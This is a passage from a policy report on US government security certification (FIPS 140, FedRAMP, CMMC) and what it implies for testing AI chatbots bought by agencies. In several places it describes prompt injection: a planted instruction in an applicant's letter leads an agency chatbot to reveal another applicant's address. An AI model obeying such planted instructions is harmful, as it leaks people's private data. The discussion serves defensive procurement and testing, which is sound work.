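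Agencies told GAO that the list helped them but did not keep up with the market. Of the 18 agencies that answered GAO's questions about benefits, 15 reported at least one. Ten complained that the listed products were not the current versions, and seven could not find the type of product they needed. New vendors spent an average of six months writing documents before testing could begin. NIAP also lost about ten validators in one year, and a replacement needed one to two years of training.

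Officials at NIAP said laboratories found flaws in nearly every product and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But they had not collected data on whether the program made products more secure, because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. GAO suggested publishing totals that would not identify individual products. Critics questioned whether the benefits justified the expense. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told GCN (2007) that the answer was "a resounding no". Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins University thought evaluation did some good but was not cost-effective.

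The strongest evidence against the program came from independent researchers, who from the late 1990s published flaws in one commercial product after another. Evaluated products held up no better than the rest. The governments eventually decided that reading large volumes of design documents added nothing, and turned to narrow profiles that specify a product's security features and the exact tests for each. According to Lipner, the American program announced in 2014 that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

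A narrow profile gives the buyer a more limited assurance, but one that a laboratory can check. A test might show that an operating system locks an account after ten wrong passwords, and a second laboratory should get the same result. The test would not show whether an attacker could get in without a password.

### FIPS 140 and the duty to use validated cryptography

Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140 covers an even narrower type of product, the cryptographic module. A module is the hardware or software, within a boundary the vendor defines, that encrypts data, creates keys or signs files. The benefits agency's payment software and the cloud service that stores applicants' files probably each contain one. The standard has four security levels, which differ most visibly in how well a device resists physical tampering.

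The first version of FIPS 140 became mandatory in 1994, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart set up a validation program the following year. FIPS 140-2 followed in 2001. NIST began accepting modules for testing under its successor, FIPS 140-3, in 2020.

When a federal agency decides that sensitive information needs cryptographic protection, it must use a validated cryptographic module. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page, data protected by any other module counts as "unprotected plaintext". The requirement also covers systems that contractors run for an agency. Agencies could once waive such standards, but NIST explains that Congress removed that power in the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002.

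Buyers can also check a vendor's claim easily. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003) rejects phrases such as "designed for compliance" and even claims that an independent party has tested the module. It accepts only a certificate number, and the version in the product must match the version on the certificate.

A module reaches the certificate in five steps:

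1. The vendor signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and hands over the module and its documents.
2. The laboratory tests the module against a detailed list of requirements that NIST derived from the standard.
3. It sends NIST a report and pays a fee.
4. Government reviewers send back questions, which the laboratory and the vendor answer.
5. NIST and the Canadian authority issue the certificate, which normally stays active for five years.

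Early results suggest that the tests found real problems. NIST asked the laboratories about the first 164 modules they had tested, all of which vendors considered ready for sale. The laboratories had found security flaws in 80 (49%) and documentation errors in 158. They had also found security flaws in 88 of 332 individual algorithm implementations (27%). These figures come from laboratories that earn money from testing. NIST also published no breakdown by severity, so some of the flaws may have been minor. Still, vendors corrected many mistakes that buyers could hardly have found on their own.

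The certificate covers only what is inside the boundary. NIST points out that a product may contain a validated module and use it incorrectly. If the benefits agency's payment software encrypted bank details with a validated module but wrote the key into an ordinary log file, anyone who could read the log could read the bank details.

### The queue for validation

Every module needs a government review after laboratory testing, and NIST has long had too few reviewers. It reported a "significant backlog" in September 2020. In 2024 it issued interim validations to reduce the queue, then planned to begin 2025 with 24 reviews a month, according to atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation*.

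Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole program. At 24 reviews a month, they would have needed almost ten months to clear the list, even with no new submissions. He reported only seven validations in August and September.

Two modules spent most of their time on NIST's list waiting for a reviewer. An Amazon security component was on the list for at least 377 days, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a record from sec-certs, a project that tracks certified products. It waited 329 days for a reviewer, the review took 25 days, and the questions and answers took another 23. The sec-certs project also recorded that an Intel module waited for 250 of its 341 days.

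The wait for a reviewer has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for November 30, 2026 contains 181 modules and names 172 of them. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for review, and nine of these had entered that stage since late October. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025, perhaps because nobody had paid the fee. Many other modules were with their laboratories, which still had to answer reviewers' questions. One Cisco module had been at that stage since January.

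Lawlor reported that NIST planned to eliminate the queue by mid-2026, partly by narrowing its reviews of some modules, such as software at the lowest security level. Agencies may therefore be getting certificates sooner but with less scrutiny. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that certification can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months, although its figure of almost two years in the queue no longer matches NIST's list.

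The validation queue mattered more than usual in 2026 because NIST had scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to its historical list on September 21. Agencies could put modules with those certificates into new systems only until that date. A vendor whose FIPS 140-3 report was still under review could lose new federal sales, even if its older module had no known problems. NIST had been more lenient in 2002, when it let agencies keep buying modules validated under the first version of the standard.

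### When a security patch breaks the certificate

Suppose a researcher discovers that the cryptographic module in the benefits agency's payment software leaks keys, and the vendor releases a patch the next day. The certificate applies only to the old version, and validating the new one takes months. Until then, the agency must either protect bank details with a module that NIST has not validated or leave a known vulnerability open. Either choice breaks a federal rule, because the agency is required both to patch its software and to use validated cryptography.

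NIST has tried to make this choice less common with a procedure for flaws found after validation and a shorter review for some modules that vendors have changed. Even holders of interim certificates could use the shorter review to fix publicly known vulnerabilities, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. But the shorter review still takes time, and attackers can exploit a flaw the day it is published.

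In January 2025, the government's cloud security program, FedRAMP, said it generally prefers a patched module without a validation to a validated module with a known vulnerability (FedRAMP, 2025). It reasons that most updates leave the tested cryptography unchanged, so much of the earlier evidence still applies. Cloud providers that follow the newest updates must keep proof that they submit each major new version for validation within six months of its release. Providers may instead keep the older module if they have already blocked the known attack another way.

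For cloud services, this policy nearly restores the waiver that Congress abolished in 2002. It is still the better choice in most cases, because attackers already know how to exploit a known flaw, while an untested patch only might contain a new one. FedRAMP also wanted to avoid giving providers a reason to leave out encryption. Validation is required only when an agency requires cryptography, so under a stricter policy a provider could comply by encrypting less.

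Faster reviews would help more than exceptions. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025) describes the current process as heavily manual and too slow to keep up with the industry. The project is building software that checks a laboratory's submission as it arrives and immediately reports inconsistencies that a reviewer would otherwise have to find. The project began with software modules, which vendors update most often.

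### Two flaws that certification missed

#### A weakness in the standard

Cryptographic keys must be unpredictable, so modules contain generators that turn a secret starting value into a long series of random-looking numbers. In 2006, NIST approved a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which used two published constants, *P* and *Q*, supplied by the NSA. Both are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which points can be added together but the additions are very hard to undo.

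The generator keeps a secret number *s*. At each step it computes a new secret from *P*, then an output from *Q*, where x( ) means taking a point's first coordinate:

*s*₁ = x(*s*₀*P*)

output = x(*s*₁*Q*), without its first 16 bits

Suppose whoever chose the constants knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. They can take an output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and recover the point *s*₁*Q*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *s*₁*dQ*, which equals *s*₁*P*, and the first coordinate of that point is the generator's next secret. They can then predict every later output, including the keys. Without *d*, nobody knows a practical way to do this.

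Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. NIST did not advise against using the generator until September 2013, after journalists reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Nobody has published *d*, so outsiders cannot prove that the NSA kept it.

A laboratory could not have caught this flaw by testing products against the standard. It would have confirmed that a module produced the prescribed numbers, but the standard made those numbers predictable. NIST also required products seeking FIPS 140-2 certification to use the published constants, so a vendor that generated safer ones could not have had them validated. An agency that relies on a government test for AI faces the same risk if the test is wrong. Publishing the method lets outsiders look for such mistakes, but in this case the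 government took six years to act on the problem they found.

#### A weakness in how a product made its keys

The flaw known as ROCA, which researchers disclosed in October 2017, was in a product. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on two large secret prime numbers. Their product is public, and an attacker who can split it back into the two primes has the private key. The chipmaker Infineon had written a library that found primes quickly by considering only numbers of the form

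*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of many small primes, and *k* and *a* vary from key to key. Each result was a genuine prime of the right length, but the formula left far fewer candidates than an attacker should have had to search.

A team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic worked out the pattern from the keys, without seeing Infineon's code. They estimated that factoring a common 2,048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor, or about five weeks if the work were divided among a thousand. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, among many other products.

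Devices with the flaw had passed both FIPS 140-2 validation and Common Criteria evaluation at a high assurance level. A tester who checked that a single key's primes were prime, and that the key signed and decrypted correctly, would have found nothing wrong. The weakness could be seen only by comparing many keys and checking whether they looked as random as they should. Many companies' products had the same flaw because they used the same certified library. Similarly, a flaw in a widely used AI model could reach every agency that buys a chatbot built on it.

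### What carries over to AI models

Laboratories can test cryptographic algorithms against exact correct outputs. For example, AES, the government's standard cipher, has only one correct result for a given key and block of data. Most programming mistakes change the output so much that even a short test exposes them. But the benefits agency's mail agent can answer a letter in hundreds of acceptable ways, and resisting one planted instruction does not show that it will resist the next. A certificate for an AI system therefore cannot give the same assurance as one for an algorithm, and could at most record how the system performed against a stated set of attacks.

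Some parts of an AI product have correct behavior that can be specified exactly, and laboratories could certify these much as they certify cryptographic modules. For example, the payment software should always refuse a new bank account that no caseworker has approved, the log should record every file that the agent opens, and the vendor's servers should reject a model file whose digital signature does not match. Validated cryptography already covers part of this work, since the agency needs it to encrypt applicants' files. A narrow profile for such controls would be easier to agree on than a standard for the whole agent, but it would likewise not cover behavior outside its boundary. For example, the agent could still send a confidential letter to an address it was permitted to use, even if every certified control worked.

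Tying each certificate to a specific version is the easiest feature of cryptographic certification to copy for AI. If AI vendors had to cite a certificate number, an agency could reject a claim like "extensively red-teamed" as firmly as NIST rejects "designed for compliance". But vendors ship cryptographic modules in fixed versions, while an AI developer can change a hosted model overnight, so an AI certificate would have to list the versions of the model, its filters and its standing instructions.

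Government review of each laboratory report would be harder to copy for AI products. It gives buyers a check on laboratories that vendors choose and pay. But it also created the queue of products awaiting certification, and the government's AI testing center is short of staff too. Reviewing a random sample of reports in depth and checking the rest automatically would keep some of the deterrent against lax testing without making every product wait. Reviewers should also collect anonymous totals of flaws and fixes from the start, because NIAP's nondisclosure agreements prevented this.

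A ban on waivers would be premature for AI. Such a ban is workable for cryptography because the tests are mature and agencies can choose from many validated modules. If Congress banned waivers for AI agents before enough laboratories could test them, agencies would have to stop buying agents or find reasons to classify them as something else. The deferral in the 2002 rule for national security systems is a better model, provided that each deferral has an expiry date and a named official who accepts the risk.

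Repairs to an AI model are also riskier than most cryptographic patches. An update to a module often leaves the tested algorithm unchanged, and a laboratory can confirm this by running the same inputs again. Retraining a model to resist one attack can change how it responds to unrelated letters, so less of the earlier test evidence still applies. FedRAMP's rule would still work for urgent fixes if the vendor reran the stored attacks before release, but six months would be too long to wait for the full test.

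## Cloud security authorization under FedRAMP

A validated cryptographic module protects only one part of an AI product. The benefits agency's chatbot would probably run in a data center that the vendor owns or rents, and applicants' files would be sent there along with caseworkers' questions. The agency also needs to know who can log in to those servers, who monitors them, and how quickly the vendor fixes flaws. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) collects this information for cloud services, which provide software or computing power over the internet.

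OMB created FedRAMP in 2011, and GSA runs it. Before then, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirement differently. Under FedRAMP, an agency can rely on an assessment that another agency has already reviewed. Agencies would need a similar arrangement for AI if they wanted to share the cost of a red-team exercise.

### How a service becomes authorized

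GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the process for a vendor that has an agency as its sponsor:

1. The vendor's service falls into a low, moderate or high impact level, depending on how much harm a breach could do. Each level has a baseline, a minimum set of security controls.
2. The vendor finds an agency that wants the service enough to sponsor it.
3. The vendor writes a security plan and hires an accredited assessor.
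4. The assessor plans its tests with the agency's input, carries them out and reports the results.
5. The vendor draws up a schedule for dealing with the weaknesses in the report.
6. The agency reviews all these documents and, if it accepts the risk, issues an authorization to operate.
7. FedRAMP's office reviews the assessor's work and, once the vendor has dealt with any remaining problems, lists the service as authorized.
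8. Other agencies read the same documents and issue their own authorizations.
9. The vendor monitors the service, and an assessor returns periodically to test it again.

Vendors could also apply to a board of chief information officers from the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and GSA, but it accepted only services it considered a priority. Other vendors needed an agency to sponsor them, and four of the vendors that GAO questioned had trouble finding one. Agencies wanted to use their services but did not want to pay for the first review. An agency that waits for another to go first gets most of the benefit for less work, so too few agencies volunteer.

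### Use, costs and waiting times

By April 2023, FedRAMP had authorized 300 services. The 24 major federal agencies had approved them for use 1,478 times, up from 926 in July 2019, so each service had about five approvals on average. Six agencies each used at least 100 authorizations, while 13 used fewer than 50.

OMB had made FedRAMP compulsory, but nine agencies reported in fiscal year 2023 that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorization. GSA, which runs the program, was one of them. GAO attributed this partly to OMB's failure to monitor compliance.

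Most of the agencies' estimates for sponsoring a service were between $69,000 and $400,000, although a few were as low as $12,000 and one was $706,000. Eight vendors' estimates of their own costs ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million. The estimates are hard to compare because respondents counted different things. One vendor's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to its infrastructure. GAO concluded that without consistent figures OMB could not tell whether it was meeting its goal of reducing costs.

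The process was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) said it had been a program in crisis in late 2024, when final authorization took more than a year and sometimes almost two. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FedRAMP issued 144 authorizations, more than five times its earlier yearly average, and cleared its backlog. GSA reported that the average time had dropped to about five weeks, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). The improvement may be smaller than it appears if GSA's figure excludes the months vendors spent preparing their documents.

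### The 2022 statute and FedRAMP 20x

The FedRAMP Authorization Act wrote the program into law in December 2022. It replaced the old board with a new one, required GSA to automate security assessments, and mandated annual reports to Congress on how long authorizations take and how many applications the program denies. The number of denials is useful because an authorization gives buyers little information if the program never rejects anyone.

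FedRAMP then redesigned the authorization process itself, calling the new version FedRAMP 20x. It began piloting 20x in 2025 and opened it to all vendors in June 2026 with a set of Consolidated Rules.

| | Older process, called Rev5 | FedRAMP 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Needed in most cases | Not needed |
| Main evidence | Written descriptions of controls, often hundreds of pages or more | Data showing whether the service meets "Key Security Indicators" |
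| Checks after approval | Mainly periodic assessments | Frequent automated checks and an annual independent assessment |
| Future | No new applications after June 11, 2027; existing authorizations end by December 31, 2028 | Main route for new services |

Under the older process, a vendor might write three pages on how it removes departing employees' accounts, whereas under FedRAMP 20x it could supply data from its account system showing that it removes them. The data is better evidence because a written description can remain unchanged long after staff have stopped following it.

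The new process also lets vendors largely define and justify their own security methods, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*. This can spare a small company from rebuilding a sound system to fit a government template, but a vendor could also choose measurements it knows will look good. Someone outside the company still has to check whether the vendor measured the right things.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP now issues a "certification", a term it chose to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization to operate. The old low, moderate and high levels became Classes B, C and D. Class A is a new entry level for vendors that plan to seek a higher class. The benefits agency would probably want at least Class C, because a leak of bank details and medical letters could seriously harm applicants.

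Few services have completed the full new process. FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions in the first pilot and reviewed 13 of them during that phase, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that by November 3, 2026, seven services had Class A certifications and the AI search company Perplexity had just earned the first Class C certification under the final rules. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government held certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process.

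Agencies have been slower to adapt. In May, most had not yet reviewed a 20x submission, and many did not know what to do with one, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). Sharing assessments saves agencies little work if they cannot interpret them.

### Whether authorized services are secure

In 2023, hackers working for the Chinese state broke into Government Community Cloud, a Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorized. They stole emails and other data from the commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and other senior officials, according to ProPublica. The breach shows that authorization does not guarantee security, but not that the program is useless, since a determined government can break into well-defended systems. To measure the program's effect, someone would have to compare breaches at authorized services with those at similar unauthorized ones.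 GAO's 2024 review covered use, cost and obstacles, and did not make this comparison.

Better evidence exists on how FedRAMP handles known gaps. In 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of GCC High, a more tightly controlled set of Microsoft office services for sensitive government data. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some anonymous.

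#### The review of GCC High

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. When the file reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where the company encrypted it. Microsoft said this was too difficult for the whole product, so the reviewers asked it to begin with email. Microsoft eventually sent a paper on its encryption strategy, but the paper did not show where the company encrypted and decrypted the data en route. Without that detail, reviewers could not check whether messages crossed part of the network unprotected.

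The exchange continued for more than three years. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended it and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted authorization. Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with the company.

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team got through only email and Teams, two of the many services in GCC High, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, partly because a refusal would have affected the agencies already using it. The authorization came with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report that warned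 agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and since met FedRAMP's conditions. It also said FedRAMP had never shared the 2024 team's criticism with it. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, said there was no standard for the diagrams, so his team could not know what would satisfy the reviewers. That complaint deserves some weight, because evaluators of early secure operating systems caused similar disputes by using undefined terms. But FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail.

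GSA did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that the program had strengthened its oversight since 2020 and that its job is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". This division of work is defensible if agencies have the staff to judge the risk, but many do not, which is why they use FedRAMP.

ProPublica did not report a breach of GCC High itself, but the authorization was still a poor decision from a later buyer's perspective. The buyer would have seen GCC High on the same list as services that FedRAMP had fully examined, and the cover report helped only officials who opened the file.

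FedRAMP could seldom repeat such a review, because it has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million a year. At 480 hours each, the 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025 would have taken about 69,000 hours, while two dozen full-time employees work about 48,000 hours a year. GCC High was unusually complex, but the comparison suggests that the program's current speed depends on trusting vendors, their assessors and automated evidence.

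### Assessors whom the vendor pays

FedRAMP decides which firms may assess cloud services, and the vendor hires and pays one of them. GAO reported complaints from two vendors that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one said it was hard to find an assessor that matched its priorities and budget. Because vendors choose their assessors, inconsistent interpretations give them a reason to look for an assessor whose interpretation suits them.

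FedRAMP knew that assessors might hesitate to criticize a client, so it encouraged them to raise concerns with its reviewers confidentially. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two firms that Microsoft hired, said in 2020 that they could not get enough information from the company to assess GCC High properly. Kratos nonetheless recommended the product. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can lead to loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should have pressed Microsoft harder.

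Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It told ProPublica that Microsoft had submitted every required diagram. Kratos also said it disagreed with FedRAMP's action, though it gave some assessors more training. Microsoft said it knew of no confidential complaints. GSA says that being paid by the vendor does not inherently create a conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors should state problems in their formal findings.

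GSA is right that problems belong in the official report. An assessor can warn FedRAMP's reviewers privately, but an agency that reuses the assessment sees only the report. FedRAMP could require the report to list everything assessors requested but did not receive. The same rule would suit AI testing, where a vendor might refuse access to a model's logs or to a version without safeguards. Agencies could then see the refusal even if the assessor was unwilling to accuse its client.

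Bergin argued that because FedRAMP had approved the assessors, it should accept their conclusions or take up its doubts with them. If FedRAMP repeated every test, vendors would pay for assessments that nobody used. But accreditation shows only that an assessor is generally competent, and FedRAMP had specific reasons to doubt the assessor's work on this product. Checking a sample of assessments would avoid both accepting every conclusion and repeating every test, provided that the sample included assessments with warning signs.

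Changing who pays assessors would not solve every problem. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. Prosecutors allege that she hid weaknesses in the company's cloud platform from its assessors and told colleagues to conceal the platform's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government. If the allegations are true, an assessor paid by the government could have been deceived in the same way unless it could inspect the system directly.

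### What FedRAMP covers for an AI chatbot

Suppose the vendor of the benefits agency's chatbot applies for a Class C certification under 20x. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) cover areas such as user accounts, network traffic, logs, backups and suppliers. They help protect applicants' files, but each leaves a question about the model unanswered.

| Subject | What the vendor has to show | What the agency still would not know |
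|---|---|---|
| Access | Users, devices and software accounts can reach only what they need | Whether the chatbot would misuse a file that it is allowed to open |
| Logs | The vendor keeps tamper-resistant records and reviews them | Whether a reviewer would recognize a planted instruction |
| Changes | The vendor records changes and tests them automatically | Whether a new model resists attacks as well as the old one |
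| Suppliers | The vendor watches outside software for known flaws | Whether the model has a weakness that nobody has listed as a flaw |
| Recovery | The vendor can restore the service after a failure | Whether the chatbot gave wrong answers before the failure |

Certified services must also meet federal encryption rules. Encryption should make a medical letter unreadable to an intruder who intercepts it on its way to the chatbot. But it does not protect against a hidden instruction in a letter that arrives through the normal channel, because the chatbot has to decrypt the letter to read it. If the chatbot follows the instruction and prints another applicant's address, it may have used only files that its account was permitted to open, and every security indicator could look normal.

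An assessor could still confirm the least-privilege limits that reduce such damage, like access to only one applicant's file at a time. But the vendor would have to build those limits into the product, and the agency might later loosen them to save caseworkers time.

The indicator on changes requires automated testing whenever the vendor changes the service but lets the vendor decide what to test, so the tests could include the model. A vendor might rerun its stored hijacking attacks after each update, or it might check only that the login page still loads.

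Assessing dangerous capabilities is even further outside FedRAMP's purpose. A certified service can run a model that helps someone write code to attack a power company, as long as the vendor protects its federal customers' data. In an earlier draft policy on new technologies, FedRAMP stated that its authorization does not certify the nature or quality of what a service does. An agency could easily assume that it does when a vendor describes a chatbot as "FedRAMP certified."

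### The priority route for AI

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chatbots meant for routine use by federal workers. It had already planned to put generative AI products ahead of others under an earlier policy, which covered chat tools, programming assistants and image generators. The 2025 route used the new 20x process and had five conditions. The vendor had to:

- offer features that large organizations need, such as a single login and control over each user's role
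- keep customers' data separate, and keep anything a model learned from an agency's data inside that agency's environment unless the agency agreed otherwise
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
- sell through GSA's catalog of pre-negotiated contracts
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

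None of these conditions requires testing the model. The rule on customers' data comes closest because it addresses a risk particular to AI, that a model might absorb one agency's records and reveal them to another customer. But the rule relies on the vendor's guarantee and doesn't require a tester to try to extract the records. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, with a plan to finish the lowest level of authorization by early November.

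FedRAMP's faster certification route let agencies use popular chatbots sooner, as its designers intended. Adding a red-team exercise would have slowed it, and FedRAMP had no agreed standard for one. But faster certification makes separate testing more urgent, because it removes a delay during which an agency might have tested the model itself.

FedRAMP's rules may also discourage an agency from adding its own tests. In *Agency Use* (2026), part of a version of the 2026 rules published for public review in May, FedRAMP told agencies not to impose further security requirements on a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate found a "demonstrable need". The purpose is sensible, because if each agency added its own controls, vendors would again have to satisfy dozens of different buyers.

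For the mail agent, though, a vendor could cite such a rule to challenge a clause on planted instructions. The agency could answer that the clause duplicates nothing because FedRAMP never examined this risk. It would be prudent for the responsible official to record that finding before the solicitation goes out. FedRAMP could settle the matter for everyone by stating that its presumption in favor of certified services does not cover model behavior.

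### Reusing one assessment across many agencies

FedRAMP shows that agencies will reuse one another's evidence if they trust a common process. Reuse works best for the parts of a service that are the same for every customer. Two agencies that store files in the same data center depend on the same locks, networks and staff, so they would learn little from a second full inspection.

Systems like the benefits agency's mail agent vary more between buyers. Another agency might use the same model to summarize public comments, with no access to payments. Both agencies could use a test of how often the model follows planted instructions, but only the benefits agency needs to know whether a hijacked agent can change a bank account. Agencies could sensibly share tests of the model and its standard safeguards, while each tests its own tools and permissions.

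The 20x process could help distribute the shared results. According to FedTech, vendors in the pilots moved from annual assessments to online "trust centers" that report on their security almost continuously. An AI vendor could use the same channel to report which version of its model is in use and how many attack scenarios succeeded after the latest update. Agencies would see any decline in the model's resistance to attack within days. A specialist in attacks on AI, not the FedRAMP assessor, would have to choose the scenarios.

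Reusing authorizations also spreads mistakes. Other agencies took the Justice Department's approval of GCC High as a sign that it met federal standards, and its growing use then became a reason not to reject it. The reviewers lost most of their influence before they finished their review. An AI model could become entrenched even faster if agencies build it into many products at once.

A time limit would reduce this risk. An agency could use a service for, say, six months while the central review continued, but the agency's permission would then lapse unless the reviewers had reached a decision. A vendor that withheld documents would then lose sales. Microsoft lost some customers' confidence because of the delay over GCC High, but it could keep selling the product to the government throughout.

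## From vendors' own security declarations to outside certification

Under FedRAMP, a cloud vendor has to let an outside assessor examine its service. Two other federal programs, one for defense contractors' computer networks and one for the software that agencies buy, relied mainly on suppliers' own security declarations. OMB withdrew the software declaration in January 2026, and in July the Defense Department suspended its plan to have outsiders check the contractors.

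### The contractors' promise

Defense contractors hold a lot of information that is sensitive but not classified, such as engineering drawings of weapon parts. The government calls it controlled unclassified information. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires companies that hold it to provide "adequate security." That generally means following the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Companies must also report cyber incidents, preserve images of the affected systems, and pass the clause on to certain subcontractors.

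The department gave contractors until the end of 2017 to meet the requirements, and then largely took their word that they had. In a 2019 audit, its inspector general found that contractors were not applying the controls consistently. Some, for example, had weak passwords or did not require multifactor authentication.

In late 2020 the department began asking contractors for a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much harm the gap could do:

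score = 110 − (sum of the points for unmet requirements)

A company can lose up to 313 points, which would give it the lowest possible score of −203. A score is more useful than a general promise because someone can recalculate it and show it is wrong, but most companies scored themselves.

One of them was MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, six points short of perfect. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, meaning it had lost 252 of the 313 points. MORSECORP did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

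### Certification and its suspension

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether contractors had done what they promised. It has three levels:

| Level | What the company holds | What it must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 basic requirements | The company itself |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | The company itself or, for most contracts under the original plan, an accredited outside assessor |
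| 3 | The controlled information that most needs protection | The same 110 and 24 more | The department's own assessment center |

CMMC does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products, so a vendor that sells the Pentagon an unmodified commercial program might never need a certificate.

The program took years to reach contracts. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the department introduced it in 2020 with five levels, then cut them to three in 2021 and allowed more self-assessment. The first phase began on November 10, 2025, and required only self-assessments. Outside certification at Level 2 was due to start a year later, followed by Level 3 in 2027 and full use in 2028.

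On July 13, 2026, the department suspended the second phase before it began and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that a September 3 memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessment from contracts, and that the pause was still in effect when a House subcommittee held a hearing on November 18. Six years after the department introduced CMMC, most contractors can therefore still attest to their own security. The suspension also weakens Congress's plan to base security rules for defense AI partly on this certification.

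Contractors still have to protect the information. According to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the department is relying on self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections during the review, with its own list of ten basic standards as a practical benchmark.

#### The argument about cost

Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, said the requirements were creating "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, according to the department. The department feared the requirements would drive companies out of defense work when the military urgently needed new technology. It asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors who would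 have had to pay for certification had an obvious reason to support the pause.

The costs can still be severe. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told the House subcommittee that he had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee. But that price included preparing for the assessment and fixing whatever would have kept the company from passing. A contractor that did not already meet the 110 requirements was in breach of its contract, so part of what contractors describe as the cost of certification is the cost of doing what they had already agreed to do.

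Lattie wanted the department to mark controlled information more clearly so that fewer companies would need certificates, and said the task force had reached the same conclusion. He did not ask for a lower standard. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company in Georgia, said that even a subcontractor that only heat-treats a part needs the drawing, and that she cannot remove the sensitive details without removing what the subcontractor needs to do the work. If the subcontractor cannot afford to meet the security requirements, she may lose it as a supplier.

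An AI testing clause could spread costs in the same way. If it covered every system that handles government data, the vendor of a tool that sorts public press releases might have to pay for the same red-teaming as the vendor of the benefits agency's mail agent.

#### The shortage of assessors

The second phase would probably have run late even without the objections about cost, because there were too few assessors. In its 2024 rule for the program, the department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would need a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) put the number of assessors at around 100 and reported that experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands. If 100 assessors each completed 25 assessments a year, a single round would take about 30 years, while each certificate lasts three years.

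The accreditation of assessors also had gaps. A defense audit found that the program had authorized two assessors that had not signed the required background agreements and codes of conduct. It had approved four others without confirming that their heads of quality control held the right certifications, according to Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses In Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks*. The audit attributed these lapses partly to the lack of a formal process for checking each prerequisite. Contractors that paid for certificates could reasonably have expected these checks, though the lapses do not prove that the assessors did poor work.

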